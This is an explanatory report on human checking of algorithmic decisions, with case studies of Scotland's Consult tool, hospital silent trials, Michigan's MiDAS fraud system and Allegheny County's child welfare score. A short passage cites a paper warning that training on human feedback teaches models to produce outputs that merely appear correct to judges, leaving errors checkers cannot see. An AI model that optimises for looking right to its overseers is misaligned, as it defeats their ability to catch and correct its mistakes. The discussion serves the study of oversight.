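# Human checking of algorithmic decisions in early deployment

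## What human checkers do when an algorithm is new

Governments use algorithms to distribute benefits, and hospitals use them to identify patients at risk of sepsis. These systems make mistakes, so organisations often use human checkers, people who examine an algorithm's output and can change or stop it.

The Scottish Government checked an AI tool's work when it asked the public how to regulate lip fillers and other non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Consult, a generative AI tool built by a UK government team, drafted themes for each of six open questions. Scottish officials refined the themes, and the tool then sorted more than 2,000 responses into them. Officials also reviewed every response by hand because Consult had never been used on a live consultation, the UK government said when it announced the results. The tool's results matched the reviewers' most of the time, and the differences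 barely affected the ranking of the themes, according to the ministry behind the tool, as reported in PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025).

The officials were there mainly for error correction, which means replacing an output that is factually wrong. The category comes from Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article on the people whom regulators place inside algorithmic decisions. They say that humans often correct errors, especially in the earlier stages of an algorithm's development and use. They cite no count to support this, but they give a cautionary example. Michigan's unemployment fraud system ran without a human check, and a later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong.

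Crootof and colleagues distinguish error correction from two related tasks. Situational correction adjusts an output that is right for most people but wrong for a particular person. For example, a program that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that blood transfusions are available, so a doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness has to adjust the estimate. Bias correction changes an output that may fit the data but reproduces a pattern that society rejects, such as past discrimination. The distinctions are not always clear. Whether a comment on lip fillers belongs under "safety" or "training" is partly a matter of taste, so an official who moves it may be correcting an error or just disagreeing.

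People may also be there to take over when the system breaks down, to give reasons that make a decision legitimate, to respect the dignity of the person affected, to be accountable, to show that somebody has acted, to slow things down, to preserve a job, or to help users deal with the machine. One person can fill several of these roles at once, and some of the roles do not make decisions more accurate.

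### Why organisations check early

Early deployment is the period when an algorithm already handles real cases but nobody yet has a good estimate of its error rate on them. The developers will have test results, but these come from old cases, and live ones may differ.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how badly a new model performed in a trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model uses ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, to predict which kidneys will need surgery. It was scored by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one. It scored 0.90 on a randomly chosen fifth of the original data, but 0.50, no better than chance, on 523 kidneys from later clinic visits. At the threshold the team had set, it flagged all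 523 as obstructed.

The researchers first suspected that the low score came from differences in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the score to 0.51, but the main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and the score rose to about 0.85 once the team saved the new images as JPEGs before feeding them in. More testing on the original images would not have revealed this problem, because it arose from how live images reached the model. Problems with data feeds and integration generally appear only when there is a live connection.

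Live cases are also good training data. Kwong and colleagues retrained their model on the old and new cases together, and it then scored above 0.90 on another 711 kidneys. Checkers' corrections can be useful for training too, because each one pairs an input the algorithm got wrong with a better answer. However, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on handing AI safety research to AI agents, warns that training on human feedback optimises outputs to *appear* correct to human judges. After enough training on checkers' verdicts, the remaining errors may be the ones that checkers cannot see.

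Human checkers also limit the harm a new algorithm can do by repeating a fault across many cases. If it decides 1,000 cases a day and gets a tenth of them wrong, and the organisation learns of this from complaints a month later, about 3,000 people have received a wrong decision. A checker who sees the outputs before they take effect will stop some of these errors on the first day and may notice a pattern in them.

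Finally, someone must answer for the decision. Crootof and colleagues accept that a checker who has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision may fairly be held responsible for it. A checker without these becomes what the researcher M.C. Elish called a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame and so protects the technology and the people who designed or bought it. This danger seems greatest with a new system, because its checkers have had the least time to learn how it fails.

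### Forms of checking

Humans are most involved during a silent trial, which *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) also lists as a "shadow trial". People keep making every decision themselves while the algorithm runs on the same live cases, and its outputs affect nothing. The Toronto study of 523 kidneys was a silent trial. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes another, run for six months at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. A model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024, and the hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them. Hiding the predictions matters because a doctor who knows that the model expects a four-day stay may plan for four days, making the prediction more likely to come true.

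A silent trial can reveal an algorithm's error rate before it harms anyone, if someone compares the outputs with the truth. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer verified the outputs against what was clinically true on site, and there were no formal guidelines for such trials. McCradden, who leads an international project to write some, would like silent trials to become a mandatory step in adopting medical AI, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. Even a well-run silent trial doesn't show how good the human checkers will be, because they don't review the algorithm's outputs during the trial.

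In prior review, a person checks an output before it takes effect. When this covers every case, as it did with the Scottish consultation, the checker has a chance to stop every error, but the checking takes staff time and delays decisions. In retrospective review, the check comes after the output has taken effect. Decisions are issued as fast as the algorithm produces them, but errors cause harm until someone finds them. Retrospective review is tolerable for a payment that the organisation can reverse, but much less so for a surgical operation.

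Sampling means checking only a chosen fraction of the outputs. It corrects only the errors in that sample, so it is mainly useful for estimating how often the algorithm goes wrong. In practice, the difference between sampling and full review can be unclear. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that experts took 22 hours to check Consult's work on a consultation with tens of thousands of responses. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* gives a median review time of 23 seconds for an earlier consultation in Scotland. If that is the time per response, one person would need about 128 hours to review 20,000 responses. Either many experts shared the work, they read much faster, or they did not look at everything.

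The lightest form of checking is escalation, where a person sees a case only if the algorithm has low confidence in its decision or a rule requires a human one. This is sensible if low confidence is a good guide to the algorithm's mistakes, but in an early deployment nobody knows yet whether it is. Errors made with high confidence go through unchecked, and the organisation will not learn of them unless it also samples cases that were not escalated.

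These forms of checking can be used in sequence. For models that help doctors choose a heart rhythm drug, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes a silent trial, then studies in which clinicians see the predictions and researchers record how often the clinicians override them, then a randomised trial, and finally surveillance.

### When checking reduces errors

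When policymakers add a human to make up for an algorithm's weakness, they can forget that the combination has problems of its own. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". One such problem, which is easy to quantify, is that checkers sometimes change outputs that were right.

An override is a checker's decision to depart from the algorithm's output, whether rightly or wrongly. Let *e* be the algorithm's error rate. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the checker corrects, and let *f* be the false override rate, the share of correct outputs that the checker changes to wrong ones. Out of all outputs, a share *e* is wrong, and the checker leaves a fraction 1 − *c* of these uncorrected. A share 1 − *e* is right, and the checker spoils a fraction *f* of these. Adding the two gives the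 residual error, the share of decisions still wrong after the human check:

residual error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose, for illustration, that a checker catches 60% of an algorithm's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct outputs. If the algorithm gets 10% of cases wrong, 1,000 outputs include 100 errors. The checker misses 40 of these and wrongly overrides 18 of the 900 correct outputs, leaving 58 wrong decisions and cutting the error rate from 10% to 5.8%. If the algorithm gets only 1% wrong, the checker misses 4 of the 10 errors and wrongly overrides about 20 of the 990 correct outputs, which raises the error rate from 1% to about 2.4%.

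| Algorithm's error rate | Residual error after checking |
|---|---|
| 20% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 3.9% |
| 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 2.4% |

The break-even point is the error rate at which checking changes nothing. Setting the residual error equal to *e* gives *ec* = (1 − *e*)*f*: the errors caught equal the errors introduced. Solving for *e* gives

*e* = *f* / (*c* + *f*)

which here is 0.02 / 0.62, or about 3.2%. Above that rate the checker improves the decisions, and below it the checker makes them worse. One can also rewrite the residual error as *f* + *e*(1 − *c* − *f*), which brings out something less obvious. With this checker in place, the share of wrong decisions cannot fall below 2% however good the algorithm becomes.

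Some real systems have error rates in this range. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in high-loss fields, cites clinical summaries by language models with hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. The hypothetical checker would raise an error rate of 1.47% to about 2.6% and lower one of 3.45% to 3.3%, a reduction that would hardly justify the checker's salary.

All of this rests on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that all errors do equal harm. If each error the algorithm makes does *w* times as much harm as each error the checker introduces, the break-even point becomes *f* / (*wc* + *f*). For *w* = 10, it falls from 3.2% to about 0.3%. A hospital may therefore be right to keep checking a very accurate system if the algorithm's typical mistake is a missed tumour and the checker's is an unnecessary second scan. If the checker's errors do more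 harm than the algorithm's, the break-even point rises.

The other assumption is that *c* and *f* stay constant. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person searches for cues that something is wrong. A poor interface, too little time, or gaps in attention, motivation and training can make the person miss those cues. In such tasks, a person who acts on weaker cues usually catches more real errors but also raises more false alarms, so telling checkers to be stricter is likely to raise both *c* and *f*.

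The catch rate also depends on the checker's experience with the system. People tend to accept automated outputs despite evidence that they are wrong (automation bias), detect fewer rare events during long monitoring (vigilance decrement), and miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). Training checkers or showing them confidence scores can help, but *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds that the benefits seem inconsistent. Workload can make these problems worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that reviewers of AI-generated research will face large volumes under time pressure, along with mistakes that do not resemble human ones.

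The prevalence effect complicates the formula because it makes *c* depend on *e*. As developers fix an algorithm, its errors become rarer, and the same checker may start to miss a larger share of them. If the catch rate falls from 60% to 40% with *f* unchanged, the break-even point rises from 3.2% to 4.8%. But checkers who seldom see an error may also become reluctant to override anything, which lowers *f*. At a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 0.5%, the break-even point is 1.2%. Theory alone does not settle whether the break-even point rises or falls, so someone has to measure both rates.

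### Measuring the catch rate

Organisations usually know how many outputs their checkers override, but they cannot work out the catch rate from that number. Suppose checkers override 20 outputs in 1,000. The algorithm may have made 20 errors, all of which the checkers caught. It may have made 100, of which they caught a fifth. Or it may have made none, and the checkers overrode 20 correct outputs.

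*Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026) gives Consult an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1. The score combines the share of the tool's theme assignments that reviewers accepted with the share of the reviewers' assignments that the tool had found. Reviewers left many of the tool's outputs unchanged, perhaps because the outputs were right, or perhaps because reviewers, who spent a median of 23 seconds on each review, tended to accept what was in front of them. The score does not show which explanation is correct, because it treats the reviewers' version as the truth and so counts any error they accepted in the tool's favour.

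An independent second review gives a better estimate of *c*. A second person decides a random sample of the same cases without seeing the algorithm's output or the first checker's decision. The sample must include outputs that the first checker left unchanged, because the missed errors are among them. The second review shows which outputs were wrong, and the share of those that the first checker had corrected is an estimate of *c*.

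This kind of checking works well only where there is a correct answer to find. When the UK government compared Consult with two groups of experts on the later consultation, the two groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Consult agreed with at least one group in almost 83% of cases, but that is a more lenient test because Consult had two possible answers to match whenever the groups differed. When experts disagree this often, a second reviewer's disagreement is weak evidence that the first one made a mistake.

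Second review also takes more work when errors are rare, because reviewers must recheck many cases to estimate the catch rate precisely. If the algorithm gets 3% of cases wrong, a second review of 1,000 cases will turn up about 30 errors. A catch rate of 60% estimated from 30 errors has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

Planted errors avoid this because the organisation already knows the right answers. Airports have used them for years through threat image projection, software that inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport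 over four years. The software had put a fake threat into 2.9% of the images.

The researchers found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. That is enough for comparing groups. For decisions about an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images depending on the half-year. The number grew over time because screeners came to find nearly all the planted images, which made it harder to tell good screeners from bad ones.

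Buser and colleagues also compared results on planted images with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items in 1,184 such tests. Those who did better on the planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the planted images measure a real skill. But the hit rate was higher on planted images, probably because some of them look artificial. An organisation that takes its score on planted errors at face value will therefore tend to overestimate its catch rate. Planting also makes targets more common, partly to counteract the prevalence effect, so a catch rate measured this way may fall once planting stops.

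The kinds of errors planted in a test also affect how well checkers appear to perform. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers, a method that can also be used to test human checkers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. If he had planted only false statements, the reviewers would have looked better than they were. How closely his mix resembles the errors in real papers is unknown.

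An organisation can use planted errors to measure *c*, but not *f*. To measure *f*, it has to mix in outputs it knows are correct and count how many the checkers change. Airports could do this with images of whole bags known to be harmless. Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms, since many of the bags that screeners rejected did break a rule, for instance on liquids. Litvak did not measure false positives either, so a reviewer that flagged every sentence would have scored 100 on any error that consists of a false statement.

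## Michigan's unemployment fraud system, which ran without a human check

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to look for fraud among benefit claimants. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS could decide that a claimant had committed fraud, set the penalty and start collecting the money before anyone at the agency looked at the case.

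MiDAS used simple technology. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five claimants against companies that helped build the system, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed "logic trees", sets of if-then rules that the agency supplied and FAST Enterprises, a software company, coded.

### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

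The process began when MiDAS flagged a mismatch between an employer's wage records and what the claimant had told the agency. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen paper letters received it by post and had 14 days to answer. People who had chosen to "go green" received it through an account on the agency's website, with an email telling them to check the account, and had 10 days.

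The questionnaire could arrive long after a claimant had any reason to check their account. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case against her, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not answer, and later admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and ignoring its letters because she was no longer claiming. In May 2015 the agency found that she had committed fraud and billed her for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

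MiDAS could find mismatches in the records but could not tell whether a claimant had lied or made a mistake. If a claimant missed the deadline for the questionnaire, the logic trees counted this as fraud, on the grounds that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency or hidden information from it. The old questionnaire warned claimants of this, but the agency left the warning out of the new one. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional.

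MiDAS usually made its findings at night, then sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. If they neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS intercepted their state and federal tax refunds, and the agency garnished their wages if the refunds did not cover the debt. The fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, from November 2013 and January 2014, went to an address where she no longer lived. In February 2014 the agency sent a statement for about $32,700, and between May 2014 and July 2016 it took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages.

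Before MiDAS, agency staff made fraud findings, and the consultancy CSG Government Solutions thought they made too few. It advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered such findings too punitive. But CSG also advised that the new software should only recommend decisions, which an examiner would review. The agency instead let MiDAS issue findings without review from October 2013 until August 2015, when it switched this function off. Since then, trained staff have investigated and decided every fraud case, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017).

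The agency therefore had no prior review during early deployment. The main remaining safeguard was the appeal, a retrospective review that depends on the accused person finding out in time. The claimants most likely to receive a default finding were those not seeing the agency's messages, and the agency sent notice of the finding to the same address or online account as the questionnaire. Appeals settled 4,955 fraud cases from this period, and claimants did not appeal another 62,784, so only about 7% of the accusations had this check. Hearings were also slow, and the backlog of appeals of all kinds passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

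### What the state found when it looked again

In late 2016 the agency and the U.S. Department of Labor rechecked 22,427 of the findings and concluded that 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). This is the 93% error rate that Crootof and colleagues cite. It covers only part of the fully automated findings, and calling the recheck an audit overstates its independence, because the agency was reviewing its own findings.

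A fuller review, completed in August 2017, covered all 62,784 of the period's cases in which the agency had assessed a fraud penalty and the claimant had not appealed. The figures below come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), except the numbers of reversals, which were calculated from its percentages.

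| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

As the state reviewed more of the fully automated findings, the share it reversed fell from 93% to 85%. If the 40,195 findings include the first 22,427, the state reversed about 74% of the rest. The 85% figure better represents the system as a whole.

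The Talent Investment Agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not due but had not intended to defraud anyone. MiDAS may therefore have been much better at spotting overpayments than these rates suggest. Its frequent error was the accusation of intent, which carried the large penalty.

The review is also an imperfect measure of how many accusations were false. The state reversed some findings for lack of proof, so it may have cleared a few people who did commit fraud. The agency was judging its own accusations, and it may have upheld some false ones.

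### Did human involvement halve the error rate?

Nobody assigned cases to investigators at random, and the two groups probably differed from the start, so the fall in the error rate from 85% to 44% may not be the effect of human checking. The agency described the second group as cases that the software had identified but that later involved staff and contact with the claimant. A claimant who has been in contact has usually given the agency some evidence, whereas a default finding might rest on a mismatch and an unanswered form. If default findings were more common in the automated group, that group would have had a higher error rate even if investigators had corrected nothing. The bias could also run the other way, if staff received the most doubtful cases.

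The review also included only cases that ended in a fraud penalty. If an investigator looked at a flagged case and dropped it, that success does not appear in the figures, so the investigators' catch rate can't be calculated.

The state's figures are consistent with investigators having caught most false accusations or none. If their cases began with the same mix as the automated ones, 85 false accusations for every 15 true ones, and they let all the true ones stand, they would have had to drop about 73 of the 85 false accusations, or roughly 86%, to finish with 44% false. But if only 44% of their cases were false to begin with, they would have reached the same result without dropping any.

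The 85% and 44% figures are shares of MiDAS's fraud findings. They leave out every claim that the software passed, rightly or wrongly, so they cannot be used in the formula for residual error, which needs the error rate across all outputs.

The 44% is more informative on its own. It is the share of unappealed accusations that a later review overturned even though an investigator had been involved.

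### What the staff could see and change

"Staff involvement" could be minimal. MiDAS recorded who had moved a case from one stage to the next, and showed the word "batch" where the software had done it. An employee had opened Mendyk's cases, but the software moved them from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the findings. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee typed in answers he had handwritten two years earlier and opened the fraud issues, and the software closed them about four hours later. The state did not publish its rule for sorting cases into the two groups, so some of the 22,589 may have involved clerical work but no human judgment about fraud.

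Michelle Davison's case had more human involvement, with employees' names beside every entry but one. The agency had sent her questionnaire to an address where, she testified, she no longer lived, and its first notice of a finding came back as undeliverable. She updated her address by phone in December 2014, but the agency did not resend the questionnaire and issued another fraud finding in January 2015. She won a late appeal in May 2017.

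Staff who decided cases used the same logic trees as the software. The district court noted that these required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant failed to answer the questionnaire. Staff who followed them would reach the same wrong answer as MiDAS, so this kind of checker can catch mistakes in applying a rule but can't catch a faulty rule.

Employers often reported only a total wage for each three-month quarter, and the agency used a faulty rule that spread this total evenly over the 13 weeks. Under this rule, someone who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other nine would appear to have earned $400 every week and hidden those earnings while unemployed. An investigator who had only the quarterly total and accepted the averaging would also see fraud.

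For example, the agency stated in a notice to Khadija Cole that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. It demanded $362 for each week, or $4,706 in total, plus a penalty of $18,824. Her case is not a clear example of a false accusation, however, because she later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy.

Averaging turned out to be the main cause of the errors that got past staff. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among findings with staff involvement:

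| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged quarterly wages | 72% |
| The agency reached the claimant and obtained new information | 15% |
| Information on file had arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| An appeals body had sent the case back | 0.5% |

The U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed averaging as proof that someone worked in a given week, so the state agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often hard to get. To prevent these errors at the time, investigators would have needed the weekly figures or permission not to find fraud without them.

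Ordinary checking might have caught some of the others. Another attempt to reach the claimant could have produced the new information in the 15%, though some people may have been easier to find in 2017 than in 2014. The 5% with no overpayment are harder to excuse, because a fraud finding requires an overpayment. Information that arrives after a decision calls for retrospective review, since it was not available to a checker at the time.

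Staff may also have worked from damaged records. Government Technology, a trade magazine, reported that appeal decisions and internal documents suggested problems with the agency's transfer of data from its 30-year-old mainframe into MiDAS. Officials would neither confirm nor deny this.

Under the check that CSG recommended, an examiner would have reviewed every decision the software proposed, which might have stopped some default findings. But an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval, so agreeing would have been easier. CSG also recommended averaging wages when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures, so examiners would have been checking the software against a rule that caused many of the errors.

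### Refunds, the settlement and later lawsuits

By August 2017 the state was refunding more than $20.8 million, and in July it had dropped criminal charges against 186 people, the Associated Press (2017) reported. In February 2019 it was still looking for roughly 500 people it owed money, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

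The refunds are small compared with the sums the agency had demanded, partly because it had often collected nothing. It owed a refund in only 13% of the first 6,872 reversals with staff involvement. The accusations were still lucrative, which gave the agency little financial reason to look for false ones. Its penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, a rise that people have linked to MiDAS, as SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* notes.

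In February 2017, the state announced a settlement in the federal lawsuit *Zynda v. Arwood*. The settlement formalised what the agency had been doing since August 2015, including having trained staff review every potential fraud case. The agency also agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email, obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks, and delay collection while an appeal was pending (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). For two years, it had to report on new fraud findings to the plaintiffs (Egan, *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, 2017). Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on mismatches identified by a computer.

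The term about weekly wages may have mattered as much as the one about staff, because restoring human review while keeping the averaging rule would have left in place the largest known source of error in the staff-reviewed cases.

Claimants who sought damages had mixed results. Grant Bauserman received a bill for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. That September the agency accepted that he had been eligible all along and had hidden nothing, and it later returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that he and others could seek money from the state for violations of their right to due process. The ruling let the case proceed without deciding whether the agency had violated that right.

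The five claimants in *Cahoo* were less successful. The trial court refused to let them sue on behalf of a wider class, and in 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for two agency supervisors. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Chief Judge Sutton (2023) wrote that the state had offered the four remaining claimants several procedural protections before taking any benefits away, and that they had not shown a violation of clearly established law. This test determines whether officials are personally liable, and a process can meet it even if it produces many wrong decisions.

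The agency kept MiDAS but had people make the fraud findings. Auditors then found that the agency had instead set penalties too low about half the time and may have missed $840 million as a result, Michigan Capitol Confidential reported. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that MiDAS could handle fraud on pandemic relief claims only for certain issues, such as unreported pay. Nobody had programmed it for issues unique to those claims, so staff could not use it to find fraud on those grounds. In December 2023 the agency announced that it would replace the system.

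## Faulty risk scores at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline

Michigan's investigators followed the same rules as the software, so they repeated many of its mistakes. Call workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, had more information. They took the calls themselves and could look up each family's records. Since August 2016 they have also used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that scores the risk to children reported as possibly neglected. For the first two and a half years, a technical fault made many of the scores wrong, and the workers did not know. Researchers later compared the wrong scores with corrected ones to examine whether workers had followed the wrong ones.

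### What the worker sees

Each report to the hotline becomes a "referral", which can name several children. The worker either screens it in, which opens an investigation, or screens it out. A different caseworker investigates by visiting the family, and may then close the matter or open a case for services. In the most serious cases, a court removes the child from the home. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) explain in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that Pennsylvania requires an investigation of every report of abuse as state law defines it, so workers have a choice mainly about alleged neglect. Before the county adopted the tool, workers could search the county's data on a family, but they had little guidance on how to use it, and the county could not tell whether they had looked.

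*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version of the tool, which contained two models trained on referrals from 2010 to 2014. One estimated the probability that a child would be placed outside the home, and the other the probability that somebody would refer the child again. Both used demographic data and records of child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health for everyone on the referral. The tool converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the worker only the highest score across both models and all the children, without any reasons for it.

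If any child had a placement score of 18 or more, the tool also showed a "mandatory screen-in" flag. Despite the name, a worker could still screen the referral out with a supervisor's approval. Scores below 18 came with no recommended decision. Screening out a flagged referral is therefore clearly an override, but it is much less clear whether investigating a family with a score of 9 is one.

### How the scores went wrong

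The tool had to fetch a family's data while the worker was handling the referral, and some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a parent with several earlier child welfare cases could appear to have none. The problem was in the live data feed, as with the image files in the Toronto kidney study.

De-Arteaga and colleagues call the number on the worker's screen the "shown score" and the number the model gives with corrected data the "assessed score". Some differences between the two had causes other than the fault. For instance, the person identified as the perpetrator might change as a case developed, which could change the recalculated score. The researchers think such changes mattered less than the zeros.

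A longer version of the study, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2022), includes a breakdown of 10,946 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017. Adding up its cells gives these totals:

| Shown score compared with assessed score | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53.3% |
| Too high | 2,652 | 24.2% |
| The same | 2,458 | 22.5% |

More than three-quarters of the scores were therefore wrong by at least a point. Most errors were small, and only 10% of cases were off by more than five points. But even a small error can remove a flag if the score is near the threshold. Of the 2,849 referrals that should have had a flag, 1,958 did not. Only 41 referrals had a flag by mistake.

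### Whether workers followed the wrong scores

In an invented example, a teacher reports that two siblings keep coming to school hungry. Their correct placement scores are 19 and 15 and their re-referral scores are 16 and 14, so the tool should show the worker the highest score, 19, and a flag. The fault hides the older child's earlier stay in foster care and the mother's arrest record from the tool, so the highest score drops to 13 and no flag appears. A worker who relies on the tool sees a middling case and may screen it out, while one who opens the family's file finds the foster care stay and may decide to investigate.

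The 2020 study covers 11,802 referrals and suggests that many workers behaved like the second worker. When the shown score was between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of the referrals whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. Of the referrals that should have been flagged, they screened in about the same share regardless of the shown score, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

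Workers were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high. They generally screened in these referrals about as often as referrals that correctly had the same score, though less often in the highest band. They investigated 66% of all flagged referrals and 57% of wrongly flagged ones. This suggests some correction, but the evidence is weak because so few referrals were wrongly flagged.

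The 2022 version compares referrals that should have had the same score, some of which displayed it correctly and some of which did not. It uses a regression that accounts for the assessed score, the month, the worker and the type of allegation. Workers screened in more of the referrals whose displayed scores were too low, with odds about 1.7 times as high as for correctly scored referrals. If the wrong scores had misled them, they would have screened in fewer of these referrals.

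This result is too good to be explained by correction alone. A worker who fully corrected for the fault would have no reason to treat the family in the example more severely than any other family with a true score of 19. Fogliato and colleagues point to the likely explanation, that the errors were not random. The researchers could partly predict the size of the error from the features of the case. A query that wrongly returns zero makes no difference to a family whose true count is zero, so the families whose scores fell probably had longer histories than the rest. They may also have been at greater risk than even the correct score indicated.

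The regression therefore rules out blind obedience to the score, but it could miss a weaker influence. Suppose that workers who saw correct scores would have investigated 80% of the families whose scores were too low and 70% of other families with the same assessed score. If the fault cut the 80% to 75%, workers would still appear to be correcting the tool, even though five in every 100 of the families whose scores were too low missed an investigation because of the fault.

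The shown score probably had some influence. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) found that each extra point on the shown score was associated with a rise of about 1.1 percentage points in the chance of an investigation, after accounting for the details of the referral and the direction of the error. If that relationship were causal, a score five points too low would reduce the chance by about 6 percentage points. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of the relationship must reflect facts that workers would have noticed anyway.

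The later study found weak evidence of automation bias when flags were shown by mistake. Workers appeared more likely to investigate these cases, and the investigations appeared less likely to lead to services. With 41 cases, neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. But it is plausible that workers defer more to flags than to ordinary scores, because ignoring a flag takes extra work.

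### What workers knew that the score did not reflect

A checker can correct an algorithm by using private information, which the checker has and the algorithm lacks. Allegheny's workers had the caller's account of what was happening to the child, including details and a tone of voice that no administrative record contains. They also had the correct records, which the tool was supposed to have too. Workers could open these records separately in a program called ClientView, so the fault did not affect what they saw.

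The two kinds of information help with different mistakes. Workers with access to the records can correct the tool's errors, since they can see a family's history even if the tool has counted it as zero. The caller's account can help even when all the tool's inputs are right, because the current situation may be much more or less serious than a worker would expect from the family's record or lack of one.

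Workers also had time to use what they knew. Cheng and Chouldechova report that a call took 25 to 35 minutes on average, including the report to the supervisor, whereas the Scottish officials typically spent less than half a minute on each review of Consult's work. The order of the work may also have helped, because workers received the score only after entering the referral information and so could form their own view of the family first.

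De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether it helped that the tool gave no reasons for its scores. If it had listed its inputs, a worker might have noticed that the tool had recorded no earlier cases for a family with several. But workers might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records, and the fault would then have misled them more.

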